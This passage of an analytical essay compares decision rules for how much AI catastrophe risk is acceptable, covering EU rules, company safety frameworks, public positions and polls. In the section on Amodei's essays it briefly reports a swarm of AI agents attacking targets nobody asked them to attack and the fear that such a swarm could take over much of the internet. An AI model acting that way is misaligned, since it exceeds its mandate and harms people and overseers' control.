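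Another substitute is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lets a regulator examine the reasoning when no test can settle the question. The regulator still has to decide what counts as safe enough and how strong the argument must be.

### The European code and company frameworks

The European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models take the form of a fixed limit but do not specify the number. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by showing in some other way that they meet the law, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to demand information or recall a model was due to begin a year later.

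The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of this code, requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, though it may use words such as "moderate" or "critical". The company must define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and explain why its criteria keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. It must add a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. If the risks aren't acceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced them.

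The code sets no figure for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own tolerance but must fix it in advance, so they can't relax it just before a launch. This addresses the worry about motivated reasoning. One company could still choose 0.1% and another 5%, but each has to justify its choice to the European regulator, which can compare them.

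OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, introduced in 2023, also relies on capabilities. Its original version covered areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues point out that they describe what a model can do and don't specify a probability or amount of harm. The levels therefore can't be used to decide whether a launch at 15.5% is permissible.

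### Anthropic's change of rule

Anthropic's framework used to resemble a fixed limit, though it gave no number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". The original 2023 wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

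In February 2026 the company replaced this with promises that depend on its competitors. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as "highly capable" if it can replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If every competitor at this level can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic promises to match them, delaying if necessary. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to.

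The change produces a different decision rule. Suppose that in the running example a rival is certain to launch with a 20% risk. A company with a 5% limit on the risk from its own system cannot launch at 15.5%. A company that compares its launch with what would happen otherwise does launch, for the same reason it would under maxipok. Under both rules, a company with a secure lead waits ten years, and the rules give different answers only when someone else might not wait.

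Anthropic's main stated reason is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. Russell describes a similar problem in Fortune (2026), where he says that the heads of the leading AI companies want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

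Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the change, adds reasons more to do with verification. The company's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It calls this uncertainty about the risk a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic also doubts that one company could build the safeguards its old policy foresaw for later models, because the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, can't currently be met.

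The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because one of the promises Anthropic abandoned was not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that the old policy already had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and later versions widened it to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic let people believe its commitment was firmer than it was.

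Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were at first mostly critical of Anthropic's new policy. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments. But they came to think it better to admit the constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a pause. The new policy requires regular reports on the overall risk, including whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, its board and an independent trust have to approve the report. These reports would still mostly be the company's assessment of itself.

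Williams and Freund also point out that a pause would have credibly signalled that the danger was serious, and might have moved others to act. The comparison with competitors omits this effect if it takes their behaviour as given. In the example, holding back is better than launching now if the rival is less than about 76% likely to launch, so a pause is worthwhile if it has more than about a 24% chance of persuading the rival to wait. Nobody knows whether a real pause would have that effect, and a company that plans to pause only while it is ahead will seldom find out.

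If a limit bound every developer, they would lose most of their reason for comparing themselves with rivals. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ultimately judge whether each developer's safety argument is adequate, but describes government action as slow. Russell told NDTV in 2026 that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each kind of consequence. A government could impose such a limit only on companies within its reach, so developers would still have reason to compare themselves with rivals in other countries.

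## How much of the disagreement comes from the rule

Two people can share all their beliefs and values in the running example and still vote differently on an immediate launch because they use different decision rules. The table compares an immediate launch with a permanent ban under each rule. The background risk is still 2%, and p, the probability that a launch now ends in catastrophe, still ranges from 1% to 30%, with a best estimate of 15.5%. V, the value of a future with advanced AI, is either 1.25 or 4.

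| Rule | Figure for p | Tolerable risk, V = 1.25 | Launch? | Tolerable risk, V = 4 | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, if a ban has no risk | none | 0 | No | 0 | No |
| Maximin, with the background risk | none | none (options tie) | Tie | none (options tie) | Tie |
| Maxipok | 15.5% | 2% | No | 2% | No |
| Fixed limit of 5% | 15.5% | 5% | No | 5% | No |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, r(x) = x² | 15.5% | 12.3% | No | 51% | Yes |
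| Maxmin expected utility | 30% (top of range) | 21.6% | No | 75.5% | Yes |
| Expected value | 15.5% | 21.6% | Yes | 75.5% | Yes |
| Minimax regret over the range | 15.5% (midpoint) | 21.6% | Yes | 75.5% | Yes |
| Minimax regret by state | none | 0, or any risk if the background risk counts | Depends | any risk | Yes |

At V = 1.25, the tolerable risk ranges from zero to 21.6% depending only on the rule. Four of the six rules that use probabilities reject the launch and two accept it. Expected value and maxmin expected utility have the same threshold but give opposite answers, because someone using expected value compares the threshold with her best estimate of the risk, while someone using maxmin expected utility compares it with the top of her range.

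### When values or beliefs settle the vote

The two committee members who read the same reports differ in this way, since she uses the middle of the range and he uses the top. Their dispute depends on V being close to 1.25. If both thought V was below 1.16, she would also vote no, and if both thought it was above 1.4, he would also vote yes. A risk-weighted chooser with r(x) = x² would switch from no to yes when V reached about 1.35. Followers of maxipok or of a 5% limit would never change their votes, however good they expected success to be.

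Among people who count the benefits, values affect the tolerable risk more than the choice of rule does. Going from risk weighting to expected value at V = 1.25 raises the tolerable risk by about 9 percentage points. Raising V from 1.25 to 4 raises it by 39 points under risk weighting and by 54 under expected value. The widest gap is between people who let the size of the benefits affect the limit and people who don't, and it grows with V. At V = 1, the fixed limit stays at 5%, and every other rule in the table that uses probabilities gives a tolerable risk of 2%.

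Beliefs can also make the rule irrelevant. Suppose each chooser has a single estimate of p and all agree that V is 1.25. Maxipok, the 5% limit, risk weighting and expected value all favour the launch if the estimate is below 2%, and all reject it if the estimate is above 21.6%. Between 2% and 5%, only maxipok rejects the launch. Between 5% and 12.3%, the 5% limit rejects it too, and between 12.3% and 21.6%, only expected value still favours it.

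Real forecasts cover longer periods and more than one launch, so they aren't direct estimates of p, but they show how often people's beliefs fall in the disputed zone. The median AI expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave 3%, and the medians in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were 5% or 10%, all inside the zone. Hinton's 50% is outside it at V = 1.25 but inside it at V = 4, where the zone runs from 2% to 75.5%. The choice of rule makes little difference at Yann LeCun's 0% or Eliezer Yudkowsky's almost 100%.

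### Whether the rule is separate from values

Because maxipok amounts to expected value with all OK outcomes valued equally, an observer who sees only a person's votes can't tell whether she has an unusual rule or unusual values. Risk aversion raises the same difficulty. With r(x) = x², a launch is better than a ban when (1 − p)² × V > 0.98². Taking the square root of both sides gives

(1 − p) × √V > 0.98,

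which is the expected value test for someone who values success at √V. A risk-weighted chooser who values success at 1.25 and an expected value maximiser who values it at 1.118 therefore both tolerate 12.3%, and they will vote together for every p.

Theorists who doubt that the decision rule is separate from a person's utilities can conclude that the distinction is only a matter of description. Whatever a person chooses, an analyst can adjust the utilities assigned to her until she counts as maximising expected value.

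But the adjusted utilities also have to fit her other choices. Suppose the government must choose between a certain future worth 1 and a launch with a 12% risk, and a coin will then be tossed. If it lands heads, humanity gets a future worth 1.25 whatever the government chose. If it lands tails, humanity gets what the government chose. Without the coin, both choosers would take the certain future. The expected value maximiser still takes it with the coin, because heads gives the same result either way. For the risk-weighted chooser, the certain future with the coin is worth about 1.06 and the launch with the coin is worth about 1.10, so she now prefers the launch. The certain future had appealed to her partly because it removed all doubt, and with the coin it no longer does.

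Savage's critics and defenders disagree about cases like this one. The case shows that the choice of rule can make an observable difference, though not in the simple vote between a launch and a ban.

A fixed limit on risk is even harder to translate into a value of V. In the running example, a 5% limit gives the same votes on an immediate launch as expected value with V at about 1.03. If a ban carried no background risk, the highest acceptable risk under expected value with that V would be only 3.1%, but a person with a 5% limit who values success at 1.25 would still accept 5%.

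Knowing which rule someone uses also matters for persuading them. Three people could vote against a launch at a 15.5% risk of catastrophe for different reasons. One maximises expected value but thinks AI would improve the future by only a tenth. Another values success at 1.25 and uses r(x) = x². The third follows maxipok because she doesn't trust anyone's estimate of V.

Evidence that AI could cure most diseases should move someone who expects little from it. It should also move a risk-weighted chooser, though less. It won't move a follower of maxipok, who needs a reason to believe that anyone can measure such benefits. The usual argument against risk aversion is that good and bad luck even out over many gambles, but this has little force against the risk-weighted chooser, since humanity can't keep gambling after it loses once. Because the same arguments don't work on all three, the distinction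 between their positions seems to be more than a matter of labels.

Economists usually represent caution through the utility function. Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare scenarios for advanced AI by total welfare and find that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in safety. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes an economic analysis in which the acceptable risk of extinction is below 1 in 100,000 if people are as risk-averse as research suggests. This limit is far stricter than maxipok's 2%, so the order of the rules in the table isn't fixed. Maximising expected value can be more cautious than every other rule there except maximin if the utility function curves sharply enough.

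In the running example, a limit that low would require a ban with almost no background risk and a V below 1.00001. Such a V would mean that the best possible AI future adds less than a hundred-thousandth of what extinction would take away. Few people would say this if asked directly. Economists often estimate risk aversion from people's choices about money, but someone may refuse a gamble with her savings because she dislikes gambling, not because she thinks extra wealth is nearly worthless. If so, inferring her values from her caution gives a much stricter limit than she would accept on reflection.

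### What drives some public positions

#### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. A book passage quoted in *williamkiely's shortform* says Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. The passage attributes his position to his near-certainty of doom and adds that the harm from a superintelligent machine could be infinite.

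The position doesn't require any outcome to be infinitely bad. If p is 99%, a follower of maxipok should accept almost any chance that enforcing the ban leads to a nuclear war that wipes out humanity. If p is 15.5%, she should accept a chance of at most about 14%. Expected value also favours a ban at 99% unless V is above 98. The position therefore depends almost entirely on the belief that p is very high, and critics mostly attack that belief. A reader commenting on a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objected that every story of AI doom assumes technology too far beyond our own for anyone to model.

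#### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 2%. The number matches maxipok's limit in the example but means something different, because a follower of maxipok would accept no extra risk for the sake of knowledge. If the alternative were safe and Aaronson maximised expected value, 2% would imply that he values those answers at about a fiftieth of what extinction would destroy.

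Many readers took the 2% as his estimate of the danger. He hadn't given one, but he then put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2% too. He thinks the race is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and concludes that research should proceed "with extreme caution". A reader asked how extreme caution differs from the regular kind, which a verdict of "proceed" alone doesn't answer.

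Aaronson's conclusion rests mainly on his beliefs about the risks. If AI is as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, even a follower of maxipok has no reason to stop developing it. He also thinks that nuclear war, climate change and other causes already put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2%. Values also play a part. Aaronson says he doesn't yet know whose side he would be on in a war between humanity and an AI, so he may not count every future in which AI replaces people as a catastrophe.

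#### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of AI models. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

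Both reasons are changes in belief. His essay contains no new rule and no number for acceptable risk. He says that extra time would have been little use in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much, but that "even an extra year or two" could now greatly reduce the danger. This is a claim about how quickly research lowers p. In the timing version of the running example, where p falls by 10% a year, a two-year wait lowers it only from 20% to 16.4%. If he means that two years could halve the danger, p would have to fall by about 35% a year. At that rate, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, a follower of maxipok would wait about 12 years.

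His values and his concern about rivals could explain why he doesn't ask for that long. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

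In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the view that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that his company would stop if it concluded otherwise. This implies that some level of risk would be too high, though he doesn't name it. In an article, Stuart Russell attributes an estimate of 25% to the head of Anthropic. Someone who believed that figure, followed expected value and had to choose between an immediate launch and a ban would launch only if V were above about 1.3.

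Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei must believe careful operation and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify his company's strategy. Mowshowitz thinks even the best safety practices the company hopes to spread are badly inadequate. The two could use the same decision rule and place the same value on success and still disagree, because they differ on how far care can reduce the risk.

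Most of the disagreement between these positions about whether to ban, slow or proceed comes from different beliefs. The rule matters more for people in the middle. Someone who puts p near 10% and has no firm view about V can reach different conclusions depending on which rule she uses.

### What risk people say they would accept

Someone may want to slow AI development because they think the danger is high or because they have a low tolerance for risk, and most surveys measure only one of the two.

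Expert surveys mostly measure how likely respondents think disaster is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which 41% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment above 10%. Respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity.

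The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated the chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 24 kinds of risk. They defined catastrophic harm far more loosely, with examples such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. On current trends, they put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24. With pragmatic safety measures, five kinds stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. These are estimates of likelihood, and they don't settle whether a 5% chance would be acceptable.

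A Public First poll for Politico comes closer. The firm surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei published his first essay. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted to continue it.

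Together, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. These people may value the benefits highly, accept more risk than others do, or think a pause wouldn't work. Both answers varied somewhat by party. About 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, while 58% and 44% respectively favoured a pause, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*.

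In the same poll, 43% found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, and 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. These figures come from a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), whose other numbers agree with the American and Turkish accounts. The question measures willingness to give something up for safety, but it doesn't specify a probability, so a person who thinks the danger is 1% and one who thinks it is 50% could both answer that they would take the risk.

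The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That suggests many people would reject both the immediate launch and the permanent ban in the example, although "slow" can mean anything from a few months to decades.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants saw preventing extinction as a priority that deserves far more resources, but they did not put it before everything else, as a strict follower of maxipok would. Their answers fit better with a rule, such as expected value or risk weighting, that weighs survival heavily but leaves room for other goods.

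We lack a survey that asks people to name the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept for a stated benefit. In an exchange on Häggström's newsletter, one person wrote that he would accept a 1% risk and seriously consider 20%. Häggström doubted that most people would, though he admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, and said that someone should at least ask them first. The other person agreed that a study would be interesting. The survey would need to specify the benefit, the danger without AI and the length of any delay, because each changes the answer under most of the rules.

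### Where the rules agree, and what would undo it

The rules disagree most about whether to choose a permanent ban or an immediate launch. If the government can also launch after ten years, every rule in the comparison that uses probabilities prefers the delay to both. A government can therefore often choose a delay without deciding between expected value, maxipok, a 5% limit and risk weighting. Maximin ranks all three options equally, or prefers the ban if a ban has no risk. Minimax regret by state also ranks them equally.

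The agreement depends on what the ten years achieve. If safety research made no progress at all, waiting would only add the 0.2% background risk, and launching now would be slightly better than launching later. Even a fall in the AI risk from 15.5% to 15.3% would be enough to make waiting better than launching now. But a small fall would leave the delayed launch dangerous, and the rules would then disagree about whether to launch after ten years or never:

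| AI risk after ten years | Who prefers the delayed launch to a ban, at V = 1.25 |
|---|---|
| below 1.8% | followers of maxipok, a 5% limit, risk weighting and expected value |
| 1.8% to 4.8% | all of these except followers of maxipok |
| 4.8% to 12.2% | followers of risk weighting and expected value |
| 12.2% to 21.4% | followers of expected value |
| above 21.4% | none |

After ten years, the original disagreement returns in almost the same form. In the timing version, the risk is still 7.4% at that point, so a follower of maxipok would prefer a ban to a ten-year wait. She could still prefer a longer wait to a ban. If the background risk were only 0.02% a year, a launch after thirty years would carry a total risk of about 1.6%, below the ban's 2%.

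Rivals would also make the rules disagree, but in a different way. If a rival is certain to launch a system with a 20% risk unless the government first launches its own, with an estimated 15.5% risk, then maxipok, expected value, risk weighting and minimax regret over the range all favour launching. A government that limits its own launches to a 5% risk would still hold back. So would one that uses maxmin expected utility, because its own system might have a 30% risk, compared with 20% for the rival's.

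Governments have so far given little sign that they would remove this problem. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The United States and China have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could help with accidents, but reassuring a rival that nobody is about to launch would also take inspections.

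Waiting can also lose too much value to be worthwhile. Suppose the ten-year delay permanently removes a share of the value of success, for example because people die who could have lived or the world misses a chance to improve its institutions. A follower of expected value would wait if the loss were below about 14% and launch now if it were larger. A risk-weighted chooser would wait if the loss were up to about 21% and prefer a ban if it were larger. A follower of maxipok would wait whatever the loss.

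Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive now, and its model assumes that 2.5% of them die each year. Someone who accepts both should launch immediately at a 15.5% risk. But at the present rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, only about 8% of people alive now would die during a ten-year wait, and she should wait. Changing the decision rule would do little to resolve a disagreement about whose lives count or how many people would die during a delay.

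### Who may choose for everyone

A person gambling with her own life can use any decision rule she likes, but a company that launches a dangerous AI system applies its rule to billions of people who may use a different one. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing his passengers. Unlike the company, the driver asks the people he would put at risk. The comparison leaves out the size of the benefit, since saving five minutes is trivial and a cure for cancer, which AI might provide, isn't. But Häggström's point about permission doesn't depend on the size of the benefit.

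He cites the first nuclear test as a precedent. Some physicists who built the bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged ignition very unlikely, though they called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The Manhattan Project carried out the test in July 1945 without asking anyone outside the project.

Medical ethics requires informed consent for risky treatment, but Häggström thinks this idea doesn't work for a decision that affects everyone. If every person had a veto, one objector could stop any large project, while anyone without a veto would face the risk without having agreed to it. A veto for everyone would in practice lead to the same decisions about launches as maximin, because the person who tolerates the least risk would decide. It would also harm people dying of diseases that AI might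 cure, without their consent. Refusing to save someone may be less wrong than endangering her, but that is a further moral claim that isn't part of the idea of consent.

Häggström instead proposes collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says nothing like this exists today. He treats how much risk is acceptable as a matter of individual judgement and doesn't give his own figure, except to say that it is far below the present danger, which he puts in double digits. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they launch.

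Voters who use different rules can still reach a decision. Suppose five voters agree on the numbers in the running example. The highest risk each will tolerate is 0 under maximin (ignoring the background risk), 2% under maxipok, 5% under a 5% limit, 12.3% under risk weighting and 21.6% under expected value. A majority therefore approves an immediate launch only if p is at most 5%. At V = 4, the figures for risk weighting and expected value rise to 51% and 75.5%, but the majority's limit is still 5%. If the ballot also includes the ten-year delay, four of the five prefer it to both other options.

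Voters won't agree on the numbers, though, and it isn't obvious that they should estimate p themselves. A government could ask experts for the probability and the public for the limit. This division works only if the public's limit is a judgement about values or attitudes to risk. If expected utility is the only rational way to combine beliefs and values, as Savage's defenders hold, the experts could also derive the limit from what people want and correct voters who got it wrong. If several rules are reasonable, nobody has the expertise to overrule the voters, and the dispute about bookkeeping becomes a dispute about who gets to decide.

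Trust makes this harder. In the Politico poll, reported by Cumhuriyet, about half of the respondents thought that AI executives sincerely believe their own warnings about the end of humanity, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered AI users and other affected people most vulnerable to the risks, and held developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with them. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and says a slowdown would allow time for public debate.

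An election would also cover only one country. If a launch in the United States carried a 15.5% risk of extinction, people in India and Nigeria would face the same risk as Americans but couldn't vote in the American election, and future generations couldn't vote in any country.
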